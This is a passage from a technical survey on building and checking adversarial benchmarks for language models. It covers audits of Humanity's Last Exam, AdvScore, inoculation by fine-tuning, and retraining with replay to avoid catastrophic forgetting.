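The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Most of the fall came from the limit on word similarity, since removing only that limit raised the rate to between 53% and 87%.

Some of the 71% to 88% of original attacks that the strict limits ruled out may still be valid. Strict limits also block harmless edits, and an edit can change a sentence's meaning without changing its label. In the human check described earlier, 92% of the film reviews altered by TextFooler kept their label. The rate of valid failures is therefore probably between the figures in the two columns.

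Loose limits can also make one search method look better than another. In earlier reported results, TextFooler succeeded more often than an older program, GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both programs the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) checked a wider range of attacks for *Adversarial GLUE*, a test built from five standard language tasks. Their checks rejected 86% to 96% of the successful attacks, depending on the task. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, because they failed to fool two other models or changed too many words. Valid examples can fail either filter, so they overstate the problem in the abstract when they write that around 90% of generated examples change the meaning or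 mislead people.

The researchers dropped roughly half or more of the examples that people did read, 30% to 40% because annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed. Deliberate typing errors passed the checks more often than synonyms did. On MultiNLI, TextBugger, a program that inserts typos, still had a success rate of 8.9% after checking, compared with 1.6% for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

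### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of its own agents and outside experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the 321 reference answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

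One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that published figures for noble gases on Earth do not include it. FutureHouse blamed such errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail. Expert reviewers also spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

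The exam's creators replied in a revised version of their preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They had commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, which they described as normal for difficult expert-level tests. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, so much of the gap between the two audits comes from the counting rule. Experts can disagree with a correct answer, so neither figure is a pure error rate.

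In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, made a larger correction after reviewing all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several models tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

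In one computer science question, the solver has to give the share of words a language model should accept when an identical copy of the model proposes them. The original answer was "less than 1", because different hardware operations round numbers differently. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. The original answer is defensible for a real machine, so the question was arguably ambiguous rather than wrong.

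Some of the 1,143 revisions fixed only a faulty explanation, which does not affect scores. The next table gives percentage accuracy on text-only questions. Its last two columns cover only those where the reviewers changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed ones, original | Changed ones, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
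| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Dividing the overall gain by the gain on changed questions gives about 26% for five of the seven models. This implies that the reviewers changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of the text-only set.

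After correction, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. We would expect this if fairly easy questions had passed the original screen only because their reference answers were wrong. But the reviewers also used models' answers as evidence when making corrections, which may have shifted some reference answers towards what models tend to say. They were also more likely to re-examine questions that strong models kept failing, so they may have missed wrong reference answers that models agree with.

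The corrections raised scores by 8 to 12 points and narrowed Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9, but they did not change the ranking of the models. The noise in the original exam therefore distorted its absolute scores, and any list of failures drawn from it, more than its ranking.

### Fairness to the model that the writers tried to fool

A test set built from one model's failures is unfair to that model even if every label is right. Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and model B gets 150 wrong, including 60 that A also missed. On a test made of A's 100 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although B is the weaker model. A model closely related to A that shares 80 of its errors would score only 20%.

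Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They selected hard test examples with a version of AFLite, the filtering algorithm described earlier, using 18 different models as the filter. Stronger filters produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models depended heavily on the choice of filter. The algorithm also picked too many examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the models were compared on the most disputed labels. In smaller experiments on ANLI and the Beat the AI questions, scores fell more for the model that the writers had tried to fool than for the others.

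Pooling failures fixes part of the problem. A test of every question that A or B got wrong has 190 questions, and A scores 47% to B's 21%. The order is right again because the test leaves out only the questions that both models solved. A third model that had no part in the selection still has an advantage, since the test omits any question that only it would fail. Humanity's First Exam, which pooled failures this way, therefore slightly favours models from outside its panel.

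### Should a benchmark be adversarial at all?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who led the SNLI project, and George Dahl raised the broader objection that selecting examples because current models fail on them guarantees low scores but provides none of the four things they say a good benchmark needs. These are scores that reflect real ability at the task, reliable labels, enough examples to detect small differences between models, and a way to discourage harmful social bias.

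Selecting only examples that a model gets wrong can make a benchmark less valid, because it removes whatever the model already does well. If the model handles negation correctly, for instance, examples with negation will mostly disappear from the set. The set then cannot show whether a later model has lost that skill, and scores on it no longer describe performance on the task as a whole.

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench, which collects examples adversarially, because fixed benchmarks quickly stop being useful. They acknowledged that adversarial collection can produce unnatural data and recommended combining it with ordinary, preferably naturally occurring, examples. The ordinary examples measure average performance, while the adversarial ones measure something closer to the worst case. Wang and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl's demand for reliable labels and try to meet it by having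 five people check each generated example.

Human checks address the complaint about labels, but they cannot restore test examples for the skills that selection removed from the dataset. Bowman and Dahl's objection is therefore strongest when someone uses an adversarial score to rank models or estimate general ability. It matters much less to a developer looking for faults to repair, who needs real failures rather than a representative sample.

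### AdvScore: hard for models but not for able people

A low model score can mean that a question exposes a weakness, but it can also mean that nobody could answer it. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, developed a measure called AdvScore to separate these cases. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and questions' difficulty together. The chance that a person or model answers a question correctly is

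p = σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is its discrimination, meaning how strongly success depends on skill. When β equals θ, p is 50%. Each question's AdvScore is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

The margin μ is p for a typical skilled person minus p for a typical skilled model, where "skilled" means above average for the group. δ measures how much the predicted chances of success vary among the best human participants, and more variation lowers a question's score. The last term, κ, raises the score of questions that separate strong participants from weak ones. The paper defines κ using the area under a curve, which equals γ for this formula, so κ is 1 − e^(−γ).

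Suppose a question has θ = 0 and γ = 1.5. If the typical skilled person has β = 1 and the typical skilled model has β = 0, their chances of answering correctly are 82% and 50%, so μ is 0.32. Here κ is 0.78, and if δ is 0.05, the AdvScore is about 0.54. A dataset's score is the average over its questions, and a negative score means the questions are easier for models than for people.

An ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?" scores near zero because skill does not help in answering it. If γ is close to zero, people and models both have about a 50% chance of answering correctly, so μ is also close to zero. A wrong reference answer should also lower the score, since skilled people who answer correctly are marked wrong, as models are. The penalty δ has little effect. It is near zero for questions where skill makes no difference, and its average across the four datasets in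 the study was between 0.01 and 0.11, which reduces a score by at most about 10%.

| Dataset | Margin μ | κ | δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (trivia questions written against models) | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (an earlier set of the same kind) | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (fact-checking) | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (questions that need two facts) | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

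Sung and colleagues calculated the scores with models from each year between 2020 and 2024. TrickMe's score started highest but fell sharply, and FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. The score for AdvQA, their own dataset, declined least. One AdvQA question asks for the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for, and GPT-4 answered "Russia" instead of naming the president. The strongest models in the study date from 2024, so the table does not show whether AdvQA is still hard for 2026 models.

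The comparison also depends on who answered the questions. AdvQA's participants included teams of trivia experts, while Bamboogle's were online workers, one of whom replied "No idea" when asked who directed the highest-grossing film. Because "skilled" only means above average for the group, a weaker group makes a dataset look less adversarial. AdvQA had a further advantage because the researchers removed questions that the experts criticised during the contests, cutting 399 submissions to 182.

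### A checking procedure

A project can apply these lessons in five steps:

1. Relabel blind. Two qualified people answer each failed question without seeing the reference or the model's answer, and a third settles disagreements.
2. Measure a human baseline. Other people answer the finished questions under the same scoring rules as the models.
3. Test several models from different families, and report separately on those that played no part in selecting the questions.
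4. Run each question at least five times and record how often the model fails.
5. Audit any model used as a judge against human verdicts.

Blind relabelling matters because people tend to accept an answer they are shown. *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests whether misleading passages cause models to answer wrongly, had two annotators check each of 150 questions, and 149 passed. But the annotators could see the marked answer and were instructed to assume that the source facts were correct. The audit therefore shows that the passages followed the intended design, but provides little evidence that the answers are true.

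Checking failures finds label errors more efficiently than checking a random sample. In the example with a 95% solve rate, 100 randomly chosen questions contain about 3 label errors, while 100 recorded failures contain about 37. But the batch should also include some questions that were marked correct. Otherwise the corrections can only raise the model's score, and reviewers will miss wrong reference answers that the model happens to match.

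Repeated runs help separate consistent failures from those due to chance. The models used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam later got a few of its questions right, which *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* attributes to random variation between runs. According to the paper, small changes in scores near zero are therefore not strong evidence of progress.

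A faulty judge has the same effect as a faulty answer key. If a model solves 99% of 1,000 questions and the judge rejects 2% of correct answers, it adds about 20 false failures to the 10 real ones. Agreement between several judges is weak protection, as a small study by Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, shows. Three model judges examined responses to prompts designed to make a weak model fail, and each pair agreed on 80% to 87% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was nevertheless slightly below zero. It is

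κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

One judge marked about 97% of the responses as failures and another marked 90%. They agreed 87% of the time, which is how often two judges would agree if they voted at random at those rates. The judges may still be good, because kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, can be low even for good judges when so few responses pass. Auditing a judge requires a roughly even mix of right and wrong responses that people have already labelled. The audit should report separately how often the judge rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, because only rejecting correct answers creates false failures.

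## Finding the cause with a small amount of retraining

Once people have confirmed that a model's failures are real, its developer still has to find out why it fails. If the cause is a gap in the training data, a modest number of new examples should fix it. If the model cannot learn the skill, collecting thousands would waste money. Liu and colleagues proposed a way to tell which it is with a small amount of data, called inoculation by fine-tuning. They fine-tune a model on a few challenge examples, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a little of a pathogen, and measure how well it then handles the rest. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes an unrelated method with a similar name, which makes a model less likely to pick up an unwanted trait during training.

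### The procedure

The method needs an original dataset, such as MultiNLI, and a challenge dataset with separate training and test parts. It has five steps:

1. Train the model on the original dataset and score it on both test sets. The difference between the scores is the performance gap.
2. Draw 1,000 random examples from the challenge training part and make smaller doses out of them. The doses are nested, so the 5 examples in a small dose are also in the dose of 100, and those 100 are also in the dose of 1,000.
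3. Fine-tune the model from step 1 separately on each dose.
4. After every pass through the dose, score the model on the original development set. Stop when five passes in a row bring no improvement.
5. Score the result on both test sets.

Liu and colleagues used the original development set in step 4 because using more challenge examples would have increased the amount of retraining data. Performance on the original set also shows whether the model is forgetting its first task.

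The share of the gap that a dose closes is

(challenge score after − challenge score before) / (original score before − challenge score before).

For example, if a model scores 75% on the original test and 55% on the challenge test, and a dose raises the challenge score to 73%, the dose has closed 18 of the 20 points in the gap, or 90%. Liu and colleagues describe three clear outcomes, although real results can fall between them.

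| Challenge score | Original score | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original score | Holds | The original training data lacked such examples |
| Hardly changes | Holds | This type of model has a basic weakness |
| Rises or not | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because they have different artifacts or proportions of labels |

### Results on the NLI stress tests

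Liu and colleagues applied the method to five tests from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). A program makes these tests, mostly by adding phrases or typing errors to existing sentence pairs. The first three examples in the table alter a pair with the premise "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history" and the hypothesis "The country's history has been turbulent".

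| Stress test | Example of what the program does |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times |
| Spelling errors | Misspells a word, as in "I have disobeyed your ordets" |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs a statement that Tim has 350 pounds of cement with one that he has less than 750 pounds |

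None of the added phrases changes the correct answer. In the word overlap test, the phrase adds words that the premise lacks, which can mislead a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment.

The researchers tested ESIM and a simpler network called the decomposable attention model, both trained on MultiNLI. They also tested two question-answering networks, BiDAF and QANet, on Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a misleading sentence to each passage.

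| Challenge dataset | Share of the gap closed | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Over 90% (ESIM, 100 examples) | Held |
| Negation | Over 90% (ESIM, 100 examples) | Held |
| Spelling errors | Little | Held |
| Length mismatch | Little | Held |
| Numerical reasoning | All (ESIM, 100 examples; the simpler network, 750) | Fell substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Over 60% (BiDAF, 400 examples) | Fell by about 7% |

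The word overlap and negation results are the clearest. A hundred examples is less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training set, so the networks could easily learn to ignore the added phrases, but their original training data had never required it. Spelling errors look like a weakness of the networks themselves, because a version of ESIM that Liu and colleagues built to read individual characters did not adapt either. The length mismatch result means little for ESIM, because its gap was only 2.5 points before retraining.

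On Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence always comes last, so BiDAF probably learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage. That would also explain its lower score on ordinary SQuAD, where the last sentence sometimes contains the answer.

Some of the damage to original scores may come from how the researchers chose the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. For each number of challenge examples, they tried several rates and reported the one with the best challenge score. A lower rate might have produced nearly the same challenge score while preserving more of the original skill. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019) introduced a variant called lossless inoculation, which picks the run with the best average score on the original and challenge datasets. With this method, many NLI models mastered new kinds of sentence,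 often after minutes of training.

### What a closed gap can hide

Every example in the negation test ends with the same phrase, so a model may close the gap by learning only to ignore that phrase, without understanding negation. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reduces this risk by choosing at random from six phrases, including "and up is not down" and "and no square is a circle".

These phrases also test only whether a model can ignore a negation. In real use, a negation usually matters, and models still handle it badly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compares models' answers to questions with and without a negation. The answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were among the models that often repeated the original answer.

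The numerical reasoning result was suspicious because a network is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation and found that three rules, applied in order, label 82% of the dataset correctly.

| Rule | Examples covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
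| If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Otherwise, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| Total | 7,596 | 6,233 |

Guessing would score 33%, since the three labels are equally common. None of the rules compares two numbers, and the second gives the wrong label for the example about Tim's cement. A model that learned such rules would do well on the rest of the dataset and worse on MultiNLI, where "more than" has no such link to a label. Liu and colleagues observed this pattern.

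An unbalanced challenge set causes a similar problem. Naik and colleagues had a sixth test, on antonyms, but Liu and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because the correct answer is always "contradiction".

### A repair that failed on new numbers

Removing such simple rules from a challenge set does not guarantee a reliable diagnosis. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) built a larger test of numerical reasoning with balanced labels and showed that a model could still learn to do well on the dataset without learning the skill.

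The templates came from real MultiNLI premises, such as "The Citigroup deal, from beginning to end, took less than 5 weeks". Online workers suggested new words for each part of a template, and a program combined the suggestions and changed the numbers. One resulting premise is "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years". It entails that the marriage lasted more than 2 years, contradicts "less than 5 years" and is neutral toward "8 years". Thirty templates produced 602,000 examples.

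After training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84.7% on that dataset's development set but 39.8% on the number test. It got less than 2% of the neutral examples right because it almost never answered "neutral" when two sentences differed only in their numbers.

Rozen and colleagues first ran ordinary inoculation, with no template appearing in both training and testing. BERT seemed to have learned the skill after 10,000 examples, and its score was nearly perfect after 100,000. Its MultiNLI score fell by up to 6.5%. Apart from that loss, BERT's weakness looked like a gap in the original training data.

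They then trained BERT only on examples with numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same templates, filled with different words and with numbers from several ranges. It did well on new examples with numbers from 30 to 49. On numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, its score was still below 70% after 20,000 training examples and had stopped rising. Results for numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 were similar to those for 200 to 299.

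The range from 30 to 49 contains only 20 numbers, which make 400 ordered pairs. Twenty thousand examples would show BERT each pair about 50 times, easily often enough to memorise which number is larger. Rozen and colleagues suspect that BERT mostly memorised the pairs. It had not learned to compare numbers in general, so the first diagnosis was wrong.

The researchers go further and call this an inherent weakness of the model, which is harder to establish from this experiment. They trained BERT on one narrow range and did not check whether training on several separate ranges would help it with a new one.

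The same method gave a different result for sentence structure. BERT's number skills carried over well between simple and complex sentences, with differences of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples. Structure mattered more for dative alternation, the switch between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". BERT handled verbs it had not seen in training, but training on simple sentences left it weaker on complex ones. A developer can't easily guess which kind of variation will expose a false repair, so testing more than one is worthwhile.

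Newer models also have trouble with unfamiliar numbers. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed the size of the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted logical errors separately from arithmetic errors. The further the numbers moved from the original range, the more logical errors the models made. Most of the models it tested were small.

### From result to diagnosis

The table adds Rozen and colleagues' check to the original method. "Varied examples" are challenge examples that differ from the examples used for retraining in one controlled way, such as number range or sentence structure.

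| Similar challenge examples | Varied examples | Original test | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | Improve | Holds | The training data lacked such examples | Retrain on a larger, varied set |
| Improve | Stay low | Holds or falls | The model learned a pattern of the challenge set | Add variety where it failed, then test on a kind of variation left out of training |
| Improve | Improve | Falls | The datasets conflict, or the training was too aggressive | Check labels and artifacts, lower the learning rate, mix in original examples |
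| Stay low | Stay low | Holds | Possibly a weakness of the model | Try a larger dose and another type of model |
| Stay low | Stay low | Falls | The training did harm without teaching the skill | Check the labels and training settings before drawing a conclusion |

A failure to improve is weak evidence that a model can't learn a skill. BERT needed 10,000 examples, ten times the most that Liu and colleagues used, to do well on even the ordinary version of the number test. Using the original development set to decide when to stop can also end training before the model has learned much from the challenge examples.

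### Testing a chat model through its prompt

A developer can often test a large chat model first without retraining it, by adding clearer instructions or a few solved examples to the prompt. If the model then succeeds on new questions, it already has much of the skill, and a better prompt may be enough to fix the weakness.

*A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (Shbita, Gentile and colleagues, 2026) describes several such cases at IBM. In one, the task was to turn a description into a diagram in the Mermaid format. Adding examples to the prompt raised the overall score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 64.6 to 80.6 and that of IBM's Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct from 47.0 to 73.9.

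Prompting did much less for GraphQL, a language for requesting data. An earlier Granite model wrote about 20% of queries correctly, and better prompts raised this only to 27%. The team then ran a "glass-ceiling test", which adds the test examples themselves to the training data. Accuracy rose to 96%, and the team concluded that the model had lacked exposure to GraphQL. But a model can reach 96% by memorising the answers. A failure would have been more informative, because it would have meant that the model could not even memorise them. Fine-tuning on 10,000 separate examples is better evidence. It raised accuracy to 50%, or to 60% when the team mixed those examples into about a million others, so lack of exposure explains a good part of the problem but perhaps not all of it.

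A model may have a skill even if it fails with solved examples in the prompt. In the 2024 experiment with irrelevant clauses, Mirzadeh and colleagues used problems such as one in which Oliver picks 190 kiwis over three days, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Models often subtracted the five. The researchers put eight solved examples in the prompt, either versions of the same problem without the clause or other problems with irrelevant clauses. Some models did much better with versions of the same problem, but others hardly improved with either kind. The researchers concluded that the flaw was deep and that neither examples nor fine-tuning would easily fix it.

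Later work suggests that conclusion was too strong. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that training on problems with difficult distractions made models more robust, even on problems unlike those in training. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes traced the failure in Llama-3.3-70B to the stage where the model selects which operations to perform. They strengthened a small group of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, all by the same factor. This fixed about half of the failures without any training, so the model already had some of the mechanisms it needed.

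A model can therefore fail because it does not use something it has learned, a possibility left out of the original choice between a data gap and a model weakness. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives another example. Researchers could read the size of a number from a model's internal activity, yet models did only slightly better than chance when comparing numbers written in different notations. Fine-tuning helped them use the information. In an inoculation test, that improvement would look like a sign of a gap in the training data.

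Prompting and fine-tuning can also give opposite results on the same data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts about celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". Asked who directed the film, the model was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on the facts in one direction only.

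*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on artificial languages, using 18 open models. Fine-tuning worked better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on different languages. Results from prompting varied much more between models and depended on which symbols the language used. A developer who gets a poor result from a prompt should therefore try other wordings before fine-tuning.

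### A control for the training itself

Scores can also rise after a little training for reasons unrelated to what the examples teach. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its answers. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, so only the remaining 7.7 points can be credited to the rewards being correct. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

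Researchers disagree about the cause. The Qwen model had probably already seen many of the problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which repeated the experiment, adds that a mismatch in prompt format probably made the model's starting score too low. Training can then raise the score just by getting the model used to the format. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), an OLMo-2 model improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training with random rewards on meaningless strings, as long as the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

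In an inoculation test, the developer can fine-tune a second copy of the model as a control, using the same number of ordinary examples instead of challenge examples, with the same format and settings. The developer then credits the challenge examples only with the difference between the two copies' scores. If both copies improve equally, the model probably had the skill already, and more challenge examples are unlikely to be the best remedy.

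## Retraining on the failures

If a small dose of challenge examples points to a gap in the training data, the developer can attempt a full repair. The usual procedure is:

1. Divide the confirmed failures into training, development and test parts, keeping near-copies of a question in the same part.
2. Write a correct answer for each failure in the training part.
3. Add examples of the same task that the model already gets right, and ordinary data like that in its earlier training.
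4. Fine-tune the model on the mixture, checking its scores on the development failures and on ordinary tests along the way.
5. Look for new failures in the retrained model, add them to the mixture and train again.

The number of failures needed for retraining depends on what the model has to learn. The experiments described earlier used as few as 100 examples, to teach a model to ignore an added phrase, and as many as 10,000, for a test of comparing numbers. ProbeLLM's repairs stopped improving at 150 to 200 examples.

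Including examples that the model already gets right in the retraining data stops it from swapping one shortcut for another. BERT almost always answered "entailment" on HANS, so about 97% of its errors were pairs whose hypothesis did not follow from the premise. A model retrained only on those errors could fix nearly all of them by never answering "entailment".

### Forgetting and replay

The ordinary data protects skills unrelated to the repair. Fine-tuning on the failures alone changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and nothing in the training penalises it for getting worse at them. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. The most common defence is replay, mixing old data into the new training.

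Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed the effect with a tiny model that learned four tasks in a row: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. Training on each new task erased the model's ability to do the earlier ones. When the researchers had the model generate examples of its old tasks before each new stage and trained it on those too, it kept all four skills without any stored data from the old tasks.

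With replay, the quantity that training tries to minimise has two parts:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on old data,

where λ sets how strongly the training protects old behaviour. The second part can be the ordinary error in predicting the next word of the old text. It can also be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's:

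D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w)).

Here p(w) is the probability the original model gives to the next word w, and q(w) is the probability the model in training gives to it. D is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If the original model gives two possible words 90% and 10%, and the model in training gives them 60% and 40%, D is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

The choice matters when the original training data is secret, as it is for most open models. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and tracked its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. For replay, they used either text that Llama had generated or training data from a different model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both. Ordinary next-word training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no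 replay, probably because the model was learning a second new kind of text.

A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of training steps. Replay lets a developer use a higher rate without most of the forgetting, though it works less well on a model with no spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without this loss. Small models with very long training are therefore the hardest to repair without side effects.

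There is no standard share of old data to mix in when retraining. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) describes how much is enough as unclear. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) used 83% general data and 17% medical data, while *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) mixed mathematics data with older natural language inference data, which made up between 6% and 50% of the mixture. Developers can also combine sources, as in the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes mixing part of the original training data of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, with new examples generated by the unmodified model.

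Replay takes computing time, but it can help a model learn the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) defines the replay fraction ρ as the share of fine-tuning steps spent on general data. Keeping the same amount of new data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, or twice as many when ρ is one half. In tests on models with 150 million parameters, the best replay fraction improved the target task by the same amount as using 1.09 to 1.87 times the target data. For Llama 3.1 8B, replay raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by 2%. Replay helped most when the earlier training had included little of the target data, and in the small models it did not help when the earlier training had included most of it. Replay may also help with repairs, since many concern material that was rare in training, but Kotha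 and Liang did not test this.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that a model can forget many correct answers while its overall accuracy stays level, because it learns others. Developers should therefore count the answers that change from right to wrong.

### Twenty rounds of writing and retraining

Adversarial NLI stopped after three rounds, so it did not show what a longer project would achieve. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages, on subjects such as Michael Faraday's childhood, yellow fever and the trial of Socrates. Online workers wrote some hypotheses that a passage entailed and others that it did not.

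The study had three arms, with different workers in each. In the first, workers saw no model. In the second, they tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model. In the third, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything collected so far in that arm. Workers in the second and third arms earned a bonus for each confirmed failure, but the training data also included valid examples that had not fooled the model.

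Each arm produced 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total. Three other people labelled each hypothesis without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a hypothesis if all three agreed, or if four of five agreed after two more people labelled it. For the final comparison, they separately trained the RoBERTa model from the start of the study, which had already been trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset, on each arm's data.

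For the main test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten passages, without a model in the loop. The team dropped 21 that too many people mislabelled. People scored 93.2% on the rest.

Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, when each arm had up to about 1,500 checked examples. Its advantage then disappeared as accuracy levelled off, while the adversarial data kept improving results. After twenty rounds, the model trained on the updated-model arm's data scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on the fixed-model arm's data scored between the two, and all three differences were statistically significant.

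An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because workers took longer to write and check it. A fair comparison at equal spending is therefore between ten rounds with the updated model and twenty rounds without a model. Wallace and colleagues still judge the adversarial data to be better value, because ordinary data had stopped helping much. For a team that can afford only a thousand examples, ordinary data would be better value.

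The researchers also looked into why the adversarial data worked better. Except for the first row, the table describes the three datasets after the researchers had cut them to the same number of examples.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples left after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different pairs of adjacent words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
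| Similarity to the closest other example (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis (%) | 75.4 | 69.3 | 69.7 |
| Entailments among hypotheses that mostly repeat the passage's words (%) | 54.2 | 49.2 | 47.3 |

Wallace and colleagues conclude that the updated model led to more varied and more complex examples with fewer artifacts. The differences are real but smaller than they look. Hypotheses in the updated-model arm were 20% longer, so they would contain more different words even if the workers had been no more inventive. The labels in that arm were also more evenly balanced, so always guessing the most common one would score about 54.6%, compared with 58.5% on the ordinary data. A model that sees only the hypothesis would beat those scores by roughly 15 and 17 points respectively, so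 most of the artifact remains.

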